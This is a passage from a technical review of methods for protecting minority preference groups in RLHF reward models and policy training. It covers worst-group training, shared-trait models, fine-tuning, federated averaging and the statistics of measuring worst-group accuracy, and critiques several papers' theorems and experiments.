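Suppose that A's preferences are as before, but B's members choose at random on contested pairs. Ordinary fitting gives a margin of 1.415, which predicts 88% of A's choices correctly and half of B's. Worst-group training moves the margin to 0, where B's loss is lowest. The model then favors neither response, so its accuracy for A falls to 50%. B's loss is lower than under ordinary fitting, but the model still predicts only half of B's choices correctly.

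The developer can reduce the damage by subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss that any weights could give that group, and then minimising the largest difference. In this example, the lowest losses are 0.365 for A and 0.693 for B. This method would give a margin of 0.86, and the prediction would still be right for 88% of A's choices. But the developer would have to estimate each group's lowest loss from that group's comparisons.

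Ramesh and colleagues treat robustness to noisy labels as a separate problem, which other research addresses. APPA's smoothing helps when scores fluctuate during training, but not when a group's score is always low. APPA avoids part of the problem because its task is to predict fractions, so a policy can match an evenly divided group perfectly by predicting an even split.

### Which groups count

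Worst-group training also requires a list of groups. Ramesh and colleagues say that datasets for research on diverse preferences often record who belongs to which group. Where they don't, a developer could look for groups by clustering users, analysing their features or consulting experts. The EM stage of MaxMin-RLHF is one way to cluster users, although a small group may have too few comparisons to train its own reward model. The federated methods require the list of groups from the start, because each group keeps its own data and returns its own scores.

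Splitting B into two halves with the same preferences doesn't change its influence, because the highest loss stays the same and so do the weights. Adding several near-identical groups to A's side also makes no difference. Both changes would alter an equal-weight average of group scores.

But worst-group training doesn't protect a group that is missing from the list. Suppose the developer lists two countries, and in each, 80% of the comparisons come from people with A's preferences and 20% from people with B's. Both countries then have the same loss whatever the weights are, so minimising the highest country loss is the same as minimising the average. The margin on contested pairs returns to 0.987, and the loss for people with B's preferences returns to 1.186, even though both countries appear equally well served.

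The US groups in the APPA experiments include men, Republicans, Protestants, people in the South and people who did not finish high school, and one person can belong to all five. A policy could match each of these groups well on average and still serve people in a particular combination of them badly. Dividing people into finer groups can identify those who are badly served, but it leaves fewer comparisons in each group.

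## When the worst-served group supplies little data

When a group supplies few comparisons, worst-group training can emphasise them but cannot add information about what the group prefers. A reward model with more parameters than the group has comparisons can usually fit all of them perfectly. The group's training loss then falls almost to zero and the emphasis moves to other groups, even though the model may still predict this group's preferences poorly on new prompts.

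### How error depends on the group's own comparisons

Suppose a developer fits a reward model to the $N_u$ comparisons of group $u$ alone, and the model is linear in $d$ features of the prompt and response. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, start from a known bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a small regularisation term,

$$\text{typical margin error} \;\leq\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}},$$

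where the typical error is the root mean square difference between the fitted and true margins over the group's comparisons.

If the group supplies 2% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, its model is fitted to 200. That model's error is about $\sqrt{10{,}000/200} \approx 7$ times that of the same kind of model fitted to 10,000 comparisons from people who agree. If the share stays at 2%, the whole dataset would have to grow to 500,000 comparisons for the group's model to be as accurate.

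How much this matters depends on how many parameters are estimated from the 200 comparisons. In the two-group example, with one pair in ten contested, group B would have judged 20 contested pairs. The estimate of its margin of −2 on those pairs would have a standard error of about 0.69. An error of that size in either direction gives B a loss of about 0.39, close to the ideal 0.365 and far below the 0.693 that equal weights give. So 200 comparisons are enough to estimate one margin, but far too few to estimate a reward model with hundreds of parameters.

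### Shared traits and group weights

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning most of the reward model from everybody's comparisons. In their method, SharedRep-RLHF, a shared layer turns the $d$ features into $K$ trait scores $t_1, \dots, t_K$, and each group has its own weights on them:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, t_k(x, y), \qquad w_{uk} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{k} w_{uk} = 1.$$

This method takes a weighted sum of the scores from a pool of reward models, but training learns the reward models as well as the weights. The developer has to know which group made each comparison. Policy training then tries to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, as in MaxMin-RLHF.

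Suppose 50 groups supply 200 comparisons each and there are 768 features. Fitting a separate reward model for each group would mean estimating 768 numbers from 200 comparisons. With five shared traits, all 10,000 comparisons help estimate the 3,840 numbers that define the traits, and each group's 200 comparisons are needed to determine only four free weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues claim a stronger result. Their Lemma 3.3 gives every group an error bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset. This would remove the factor of seven for the group with a 2% share. But the lemma cannot hold in general. If a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights, yet the bound on its error would still be small. The proof adds up the errors over all the groups' comparisons and then treats the total as if every group had the same error.

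A shared model saves data only if it has fewer traits than there are groups, or if something else restricts the fit, such as a penalty or early stopping. With two groups and at least two traits, each group can put all its weight on its own trait. The shared model can then reproduce any pair of separate reward models, so an exact fit would give the same result as fitting each group separately.

Theorem 3.4 compares two policies trained for the same group, one with a separate reward model and one with the shared one. If the policies differ, the theorem states that the shared model's advantage in the group's true reward is at least

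$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u - 2\,\eta_N\,\kappa.$$

Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, $\xi_u$ is a minimum difference in reward between responses, $\eta_N$ is the error bound from Lemma 3.3, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly the data cover the policy's typical responses. As $N$ grows, $\eta_N$ shrinks and a positive advantage remains. The lemma's flaw also affects the theorem, which further requires $\xi_u$ to be positive for every reward model in the permitted set. But the paper's definition of that set includes a model that scores every response zero, which makes $\xi_u$ zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

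Theorem 4.2 gives a number of comparisons that is enough to bring the lowest group's reward, after the KL penalty, within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This number is the larger of two quantities. The first grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as much data. The second is the data used to identify the worst-off group, and it grows roughly as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in entropy between that group's ideal policy and any other group's. Halving that gap takes about sixteen times as much data.

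The second quantity depends on a claim that the group with the lowest reward always has the ideal policy with the highest entropy. This claim cannot hold in general, because the arbitrary constant in a group's scores affects its reward but not its ideal policy. The theorem also sets no minimum number of comparisons for each group.

### What a small group has to supply itself

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a similar design and separate the two sources of error. Everybody shares a representation with $k$ traits, each person has $k$ weights, and each person supplies $n$ of the $N$ comparisons. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall of a person's policy is at most of the order of

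$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,S}{N} + \frac{k}{n}},$$

where $S$ measures the complexity of everything the model has to learn from the pooled data. Comparisons from anybody reduce $kS/N$, but only the person's own comparisons reduce $k/n$. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound: in the worst case, no method can bring the shortfall below the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. A group with its own weights is in the same position as a person here, so other people's data cannot replace its own entirely.

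The saving can still be large, because $k$ is usually much smaller than the number of features. It also extends to people whose comparisons weren't used to learn the traits, since the upper bound is almost the same for them. When a new group appears, a developer could therefore freeze the traits and fit only a few weights.

The upper bound assumes that people's weights are spread fairly evenly over all the traits. Suppose there are two traits, and 98% of people care only about the first and 2% only about the second. An even spread would have half the people on each, so the second trait has one twenty-fifth of the assumed support. The majority's choices do not depend on that trait, so the model cannot learn to recognise it from them, however many there are.

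A small group therefore benefits from sharing if other people's choices also reveal the traits it cares about. The group can weight those traits differently from others, or even want the opposite, provided the model can represent both directions. But if a group wants answers to respect a religious rule that doesn't affect anyone else's choices, it has to supply the comparisons that teach the model that rule.

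Park and colleagues also consider sorting people into clusters with one reward model each. With more clusters, each model serves people whose preferences are more alike but has less data, so its estimates are noisier. The best number of clusters depends on how much data each person supplies, so a division that suits a large dataset may be too fine for a small one.

### Results at different minority shares

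Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with MaxMin-RLHF's separate reward models on three tasks, each with two simulated groups:

- For film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity.
- For school mathematics, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to step-by-step Socratic explanation.
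- For dialogue, the majority gave 30% of the weight to helpfulness and 70% to harmlessness, while the minority cared only about helpfulness.

The table gives the minority's average true score for the first two tasks. A policy trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

| Minority share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
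|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the film reviews, as expected, the minority's score fell by 12% under separate models as its share dropped from 20% to 1%, compared with 5% under shared traits. On mathematics, scores did not consistently fall with the minority's share. Separate models did worse at a 5% share than at 1%, and the shared method scored higher at 1% than at 20%. The reported error ranges are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they probably do not include differences between training runs. Separate models did better than the shared method at 15% and 20%, as expected once a group has enough data of its own, but this could also be chance.

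The film-review majority also gained. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the majority's score was 0.445 with separate models and 0.693 with shared traits, even though its own reward model already had the other 99%. This may be because MaxMin-RLHF spent much of its training on the minority's badly estimated reward, which harmed the policy for everyone.

In the dialogue task, which the paper calls preliminary, sharing traits did worse by the standard of the worst-served group, because the majority had the lower score and sharing lowered it further. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329, while the minority's rose from −0.038 to 0.017. When it supplied 10%, the majority's score fell from −0.221 to −0.244. The minority's win rate against a policy trained on the true scores rose by only 1 point in the 1% case and 2 points in the 10% case.

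All three tasks had two groups, and the researchers used 2 or 16 traits, so an exact fit would have gained nothing from sharing. The improvements must come from something else in training, perhaps from stopping after three to five passes through the data. The researchers did not test this or include fitted or equal weights on a fixed pool in their experiments.

### Fine-tuning a majority model on minority data

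A developer can also begin with a model trained on everybody and adapt it to the small group. PAFO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, does this in three steps:

1. Train a reward model on all the data. It receives an identifier for the user and examples of the user's past choices, and it mostly reflects the majority.
2. Fine-tune a copy on each minority group's comparisons.
3. Train a single final model, starting from one of these fine-tuned copies, to reproduce the margins of whichever model suits each comparison's group.

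The third step uses the loss

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{BT}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{distil}},$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual log loss on people's choices. $L_{\text{distil}}$ is the cross-entropy between the probability the group's model gives and the one the final model gives. The method needs group labels in training, but not when people use the final model.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on two sets of simulated users. In DSP, the dataset with five types of preference, 500 users supplied 20 comparisons each. A type with a 5% share therefore had 500 of the 10,000 comparisons. In Personal-LLM, 100 users supplied 20 training comparisons each, and the minority was the 15 users whose choices the others agreed with least.

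| Model | DSP, small types | DSP, large types | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all data | 69.67% | 78.40% | 70.33% | 89.29% |
| Then fine-tuned on minority data | 82.73% | 49.41% | 86.67% | 74.47% |
| Extra weight on minority data | 72.73% | 76.38% | 73.33% | 90.12% |
| PAFO | 74.47% | 78.72% | 75.00% | 91.06% |

Fine-tuning raises accuracy for the small types in DSP by 13 points, so even a few hundred comparisons per type can be useful when the model has already learned from everybody. But it lowers accuracy for the large types by 29 points. PAFO produces a single model that keeps the large types' accuracy and about a third of the small types' gain. A developer who knows each user's group could instead keep two models, using the fine-tuned one for the small types and the original for the large types. This would be more accurate than PAFO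 for the small types (82.73% against 74.47%) and almost as accurate for the large types (78.40% against 78.72%).

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scores only 31.47% for the small types. Most of the improvement over that score comes from using information about the user. The model trained on all data reaches 69.67%, and PAFO adds another 4.80 points. In Personal-LLM, the minority has 300 test comparisons, so chance could explain part of its 4.67-point gain.

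The simulated users also made the task easier than it would be with people. In DSP, a user always preferred the response in the matching style, so there were no accidental choices to average out. The experiments do not include a model trained from scratch on minority data, so they do not measure how much of the fine-tuned models' accuracy came from their shared starting point.

### A shared starting point and unequal groups

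A shared starting model can favour the larger groups. Kim, Cho and colleagues studied this in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), using a federated system, where the comparisons stay on users' devices. In each round, five users train copies of the reward model on their own data, and the server averages the copies' parameters. After the last round, each user fine-tunes their own copy of the averaged model.

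The researchers simulated 40 users with about 1,200 training comparisons each. The users fell into four groups, based on whether they preferred elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they preferred humorous or serious ones. The groups had either 10 users each or 15, 15, 5 and 5. The table gives the average accuracy over all users after 200 rounds, before and after 10 steps of fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Group sizes | Before | After 10 steps |
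|---|---|---|---|
| Federated average | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50.40% | 93.45% |
| Separate model for each group | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| Federated average | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 61.80% | 61.75% |
| Separate model for each group | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 92.10% | 91.50% |
| Federated average, balanced sampling | 15, 15, 5, 5 | 54.95% | 92.35% |

With equal groups, the averaged model at first predicts no better than a coin flip, but after 10 steps it is slightly more accurate than separate models. Kim and colleagues explain that all users teach it to tell, say, a humorous answer from a serious one, while their opposite preferences cancel out. Its wrong predictions have an average margin of only −2.34, so a few steps can reverse most of them.

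When the groups are unequal, the preferences no longer cancel. Wrong predictions have an average margin of −27.02, and 10 steps correct only 2% of them. Balanced sampling draws one user from each group in every round, plus a fifth user at random. This brings the average margin to −3.65, and 10 steps then correct 91% of the wrong predictions.

Lack of data can hardly explain this failure, since each small group had about 6,000 training comparisons. Group size alone does not explain it either, because one of the two large groups also improved slowly. More training helped a lot. With 400 rounds, the ordinary average reached 90.55% after 10 steps and 93.80% after 80, about the same as the 93.75% with balanced sampling. Imbalance therefore delayed adaptation but did not prevent it. The delay could still leave a user with poor predictions if they supply little data or can run only a few steps.

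The full method, FedGD, finds the groups by clustering users, so it does not need group labels. It recovered the four simulated groups exactly, and accuracy stayed above 90% when the researchers asked for only two or three clusters. On summaries judged by 34 human annotators, it reached 64.41% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 63.00% for ordinary federated averaging. The main comparison used one random seed, and accuracy varied by about 7 to 9 points between annotators, so the difference is weak evidence of a benefit for real groups.

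### Choosing by sample size

A pool of finished reward models can serve as a shared representation with fixed traits, so the group's data only have to determine the weights. In the two-group example, with one pair in ten contested, replacing equal weights with B's ideal weights lowers B's average loss by 0.033. The earlier break-even formula shows roughly how many of B's own comparisons it would take to beat equal weights, if each option could reach the same best loss.

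| What B's comparisons have to determine | Comparisons needed from B |
|---|---|
| Weights on 3 reward models | about 30 |
| Weights on 10 reward models | about 140 |
| A separate reward model with 768 features | about 11,700 |

Penalties lower these numbers, and a fine-tuned model needs fewer comparisons than one trained from scratch. No experiment compares all four options below, so the boundaries between them are inferences. These inferences assume a pool of about ten models and a known group for each user.

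| Comparisons from the group | Reasonable choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 100 | Equal weights, after correcting for near-copies in the pool | Inference from the break-even formula |
| About 100 to 500 | Weights fitted to the group's comparisons and shrunk towards equality | Inference from the same formula |
| About 500 to several thousand | A shared representation adapted to the group, if other people's choices reveal the traits it cares about | PAFO's gains with 500 comparisons per small type |
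| Many thousands | Separate group models if the groups have little in common, otherwise a shared representation | Mixed results in the mathematics and federated experiments |

The boundaries depend on the amount of disagreement. If only one pair in a hundred were contested, the gain from suitable weights would be a tenth as large, and fitting weights on ten models would take about 1,400 comparisons from the group instead of 140. Equal weights would then remain reasonable until the group had supplied more data, provided the pool contains a model that reflects the group's preferences. If no model does, fitting the weights cannot help either, and the developer needs new comparisons from the group to train one.

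## Checking whether a group is protected, in the reward scores and in the trained policy

The sample sizes at which one method should overtake another come partly from formulas, so a developer needs to check them with real reward models and preference data. The first step is to measure how well each method predicts each group's choices as the amount of data grows. The second is to train a policy on the combined score and measure how well its responses serve each group, because accurate predictions don't guarantee good responses.

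### A test with growing data

The developer needs a frozen pool of reward models and a set of comparisons labelled by group, none of which the models have trained on. The test has six steps:

1. Set aside some people from every group, with at least several hundred comparisons per group, and use them as the test set throughout.
2. Fix the group shares, for example at 80% and 20%, and draw training sets of 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 comparisons from everyone else.
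3. On each training set, fit four combinations: equal weights with one multiplier, fitted weights, a gate, and weights from worst-group training. Choose penalties and other settings without looking at the test set.
4. Record the log loss and accuracy for every group.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with about 20 random seeds, which change the comparisons drawn and the gate's starting values.
6. Repeat the whole series with the smaller group held at 60 comparisons while the total grows, so that its share shifts from 20% to 0.6%.

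In the two-group example, the two series should give different curves. The table shows group B's loss on contested pairs under fitted weights, leaving out estimation error.

| Total comparisons | B's loss, share fixed at 20% | B's share when it supplies only 60 | B's loss with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.186 | 20% | 1.186 |
| 1,000 | 1.186 | 6% | 1.609 |
| 3,000 | 1.186 | 2% | 1.785 |
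| 10,000 | 1.186 | 0.6% | 1.856 |

Equal weights would give 0.693 in every row. Worst-group training would also average close to 0.693, but if one pair in ten is contested, B's 60 comparisons include only about six contested pairs. Worst-group results in the second series could therefore vary widely between seeds, even when the total reaches 10,000. Results for a gate that receives the user's group could vary for the same reason.

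Running several seeds shows how much the results depend on the training sample, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the test set, because every run is scored on the same comparisons. For a group with 80% accuracy and 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error from the test set is about 1.3 points however many seeds the developer runs.

Comparing two methods' predictions pair by pair on the same test set measures the difference in accuracy more precisely than comparing their separate accuracies. If the methods predict different winners for 10% of 1,000 pairs, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give 1.8 points.

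One person's choices tend to resemble each other. If five people supply ten comparisons each, and prediction errors on the same person's comparisons have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 comparisons give only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling people, with all their comparisons, rather than individual comparisons.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* is a useful example of how to report results by group. The paper chooses mixtures of language models that people should prefer to any single model. It reports results for every group on a held-out 20% of votes, with standard errors from 200 resamples. On LMArena, the mixture chosen from pooled votes had a win rate about 6 points higher on the votes used to choose it than on the held-out votes, so reporting only the higher figure would have overstated its performance.

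### Why the worst group can seem to improve

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several measurements, so it is often low partly by chance. Suppose ten groups all have a true accuracy of 70%. With 50 test comparisons per group, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 6.5 points, and the lowest of the ten averages about 60%. With 5,000 per group, the lowest averages about 69%, a 9-point rise due entirely to the larger test sample.

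For $G$ groups with the same true accuracy $a$ and $n$ test comparisons each, the average lowest measurement is approximately

$$a - c_G \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

where $c_G$ is the average of the largest of $G$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Test comparisons per group | Lowest of 2 groups | Lowest of 10 groups | Lowest of 50 groups |
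|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.3% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| 500 | 68.8% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| 5,000 | 69.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |

A developer can easily make this mistake by always holding out 20% of the data for testing. With ten equal groups, a dataset of 2,500 comparisons leaves 50 test comparisons per group, and one of 250,000 leaves 5,000. The larger dataset would seem to protect the worst-served group better even if the extra training data had no effect.

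Using the same test set at every training size removes this false trend, but comparisons between methods can still be misleading. Suppose one method gives all ten groups an accuracy of 70%, while another gives nine groups 75% and the tenth 62%. With 50 test comparisons per group, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 60% for both. The first method's true worst-group accuracy is 8 points higher, but any of its ten groups can score low by chance. This especially affects worst-group training, which tends to make groups more equal.

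The developer can correct for this by choosing the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so when all ten groups have a true accuracy of 70%, the result averages 70%. They can repeat this over many random splits and average the results.

The split is also unreliable with small samples. If nine groups have a true accuracy of 70% and one has 60%, 25 comparisons per group in each half identify the worst group only a little over a third of the time, and the estimate of its accuracy averages about 66%, which is too high. With 2,500 per group in each half, the worst group is almost always identified and the estimate is close to 60%. A small test set therefore can't establish that every group is protected, and the developer should report each group's confidence interval beside the worst-group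 figure. With 50 comparisons and 70% accuracy, a 95% interval extends about 13 points on each side.

### Data that record who gave each preference

The test needs data that show which person or group made each choice. With PRISM, the dataset of conversations with users in many countries, a developer can group people by country. The PRISM test set used in *PEBS* had about 19 comparisons per person. That can be enough to compare groups, but the accuracy measured for one person would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so low accuracy for one country may mean that its participants' prompts were harder to judge, not that their preferences were unusual.

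DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, avoids that difficulty because people from different backgrounds rated the same conversations. It is well suited to testing whether a safety score matches each group's judgement. But its ratings are of single conversations, so it can't directly test how well margins predict choices between two responses. HUMAINE does include comparisons. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* also uses HUMAINE and groups its annotators by ethnic group.

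MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. In their study of annotator disagreement, Zhang and colleagues released the individual labels for both datasets, which had previously been available only in combined form. By their definition, preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

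Several labels per pair can show whether a reward model is too confident. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, one large published reward model still gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average. But four annotators per pair are too few to identify every contested pair. If 80% of people prefer one response and 20% the other, four random annotators will all agree about 41% of the time. A developer also has to link each annotator's labels across pairs to find out whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

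### RMGAP: preferences written into the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow different preferences when the prompt states them. The benchmark has 1,097 items covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each item, language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles, which vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure.

For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes it the best of the four. For example, in an item on the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Every prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164.

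A reward model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The next table compares such a model with the strongest of the 24 reward models on each measure. Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
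|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking for every prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |

Even the strongest reward models miss the best response about half the time, although the prompt describes what the user wants. If no model in a pool responds to a stated preference, reweighting their scores can do little to correct this. Developers can therefore use RMGAP to help choose the pool and to test a gate that receives the prompt.

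RMGAP cannot show whether a group of people is protected, because it contains no data about people. Its users who want different things always send different prompts, but the hardest cases in practice are those where they send the same one. Zhou and Li also point out that they didn't train policies to see whether better scores lead to better responses, and that the prompts and responses come from language models and are all in English.

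### Simulated personas

Many experiments on group preferences use simulated people because a researcher can then set the group shares and know every preference exactly. Such experiments are useful for checking whether a method works when its assumptions hold. But the researcher also decides how strongly the groups disagree and how consistently their members choose, so the results don't show how well the method would serve real groups.

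*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), for example, used a language model to write song reviews as seven personas. One is a 13-year-old who loves pop and dislikes metal. Every persona reviews its own genre favourably and other genres unfavourably. Real listeners are less predictable and don't fall into seven groups with known labels. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments had a further problem, because the same language model played the users and judged the responses.

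Small simulated studies also have the usual sampling problems. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026). Twenty raters preferred concise answers, twenty detailed ones and twenty technical ones, with 80% to 85% consistency within each group. They fitted one reward model to all the comparisons, then clustered the raters and fitted a separate model to each cluster.

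| Group | One reward model | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Separate models clearly predicted better overall than the single model. The paper calls Mode 1 the majority and the other two minorities, but all three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment can't show that group size caused the difference. The single model was less accurate than chance. It had 768 inputs and only about 730 training comparisons, so overfitting, along with the conflict between groups, may explain part of its failure.

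The gaps are uncertain because each group has few test comparisons. Testing on a quarter of the raters leaves about 80 per group, if the test raters were evenly spread. If true accuracy were 68% for all three groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points, almost the same as the 9.6 points reported for the separate models. Even a gap as large as the single model's 15.9 points could arise by chance about one time in ten. Gopinadh and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals. They also scored fixed responses without training a policy.

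### From accurate scores to a trained policy

A combined score can be accurate for a group and still have little effect on the responses the group receives, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margins. Suppose the combined score ranks every pair correctly for two groups but gives margins of 2 for one group's preferences and 0.02 for the other's. With $\beta = 1$, exact policy training multiplies the odds of the first group's preferred response by 7.4 and the second's by 1.02. Log loss would be higher for the second group, which is another reason to report it alongside accuracy.

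A policy also learns slowly from responses it rarely writes. Suppose it gives a group's preferred response with probability $p$ and a worse response otherwise. A small increase $h$ in the log-odds of the preferred response raises its probability by about $p(1-p)h$. The gradient is therefore proportional to the margin times $p(1-p)$, so with the same margin it is about 250 times smaller at $p = 0.001$ than at $p = 0.5$.

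Many developers train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which rescales rewards before each step. "Group" here means a batch of responses to one prompt, not a group of people. If response $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the batch. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

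Wang and colleagues examine a reward that is 1 if a response passes a user's standard and 0 if it fails. If responses pass with probability $p$, the reward's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by this standard deviation turns the factor $p(1-p)$ into $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Pass rate | Factor without the division | Factor in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

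A group of people with a pass rate of 0.5 therefore has 1.7 times as much influence on training as an equally large group with a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9. Without the division the ratio would be 2.8, so the normalisation reduces the imbalance in this example, although Wang and colleagues blame the normalisation for it.

Their method, Personalized GRPO, replaces the batch's mean and standard deviation with those of all past rewards for users with similar preferences. They claim this gives every preference group an equitable gradient whatever its pass rate, but their own example doesn't support that. If a group's pass rate is steady and the same for all prompts, its past rewards also have mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the factors are again 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5.

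The method can still help when batches are small. With a pass rate of 0.1 and eight responses per prompt, 43% of batches contain no passing response, and GRPO learns nothing from them. Averaged over all batches, GRPO's factors fall to about 0.21 at pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and to 0.46 at 0.5. Using past rewards restores the factors to 0.3 and 0.5, which reduces the ratio between them from 2.2 to 1.7.

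Wang and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-1M, a dataset of film ratings. The policy had to predict which of four films a user watched next, given the user's age, gender, occupation and recent films. The researchers clustered users by these demographic features and measured the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between clusters |
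|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Personalized GRPO, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

With ten clusters, average accuracy rose by almost 4 points over GRPO, but the gap between clusters narrowed by only about 1 point. Variational preference learning had nearly the same average but twice the gap, so the average alone would not have shown a large difference between clusters.

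The effect of the number of clusters is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the wide gap at 50 clusters to a lack of training samples in each cluster. Using more, smaller clusters would also widen the measured gap by chance, for the same reason that it lowers the measured minimum. The paper gives no intervals for the gaps and doesn't report the worst cluster's accuracy. The experiment rewarded correct predictions of real behaviour, so it doesn't test a combined reward model.

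### Users whose rewards are hard to optimise

The clearest evidence that accurate reward models can fail some users comes from simulated robots. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) scripted users to prefer a certain robot speed and, in some tasks, a certain energy use or height. They trained a separate reward model for each user until it predicted at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, then trained a separate policy for each user from the same untrained starting policy.

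Each user had their own reward and policy, so neither averaging nor conflict between groups could do any harm, but many users were still badly served. A user's satisfaction is 1 if the robot moves exactly as the user wants and falls towards 0 as its movement departs from that. For a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even when the researchers increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. The untrained policy rarely came near that speed, so it received little guidance on how to reach it.

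Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for some users as starting points for others:

1. Train the policy on one user's reward model and save the result.
2. Run every saved policy and score its behaviour with every user's reward model.
3. Leave out users whom no saved policy serves reasonably well yet. Among the rest, choose the user with the lowest score and continue training from the saved policy that suits that user best.
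4. Repeat, then give each user the saved policy that scores highest under their own reward model.

So a policy that has learned to run at a moderate speed can become the starting point for a faster one. The table shows satisfaction for 100 users whose preference labels contained no noise.

| Robot and preference | Ordinary training, mean | Ordinary training, worst user | CurriPO, mean | CurriPO, worst user |
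|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed | 0.352 | 0.001 | 0.512 | 0.235 |
| HalfCheetah, speed and energy | 0.227 | 0.018 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.309 | 0.008 | 0.415 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.142 | 0.011 | 0.280 | 0.077 |

Training order mattered. For the target speed of 5 in a group of 12 users, CurriPO reached 0.445, while training on the same intermediate users in random order reached 0.128. Letting users choose among the policies from ordinary training helped only slightly, because none of those policies had learned the missing behaviour.

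The problem may be less severe for language models, because preferences about text may not have the natural order that speeds do, with easy targets leading to harder ones, and because a pretrained model can already write in many styles. Kim and Choi leave language models and real users to future work. Their result still means that a developer can't use the accuracy of a group's reward model, even at 90%, to infer how much the group benefits.

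### Measuring what each group receives

The second stage of the check is therefore to train a policy with each way of combining the scores, using the same starting model and prompts. The developer should compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model, because the overall size of the weights affects how far training moves a policy. Saving policies at several distances also lets the developer see whether a group gains early in training and loses later through overoptimisation.

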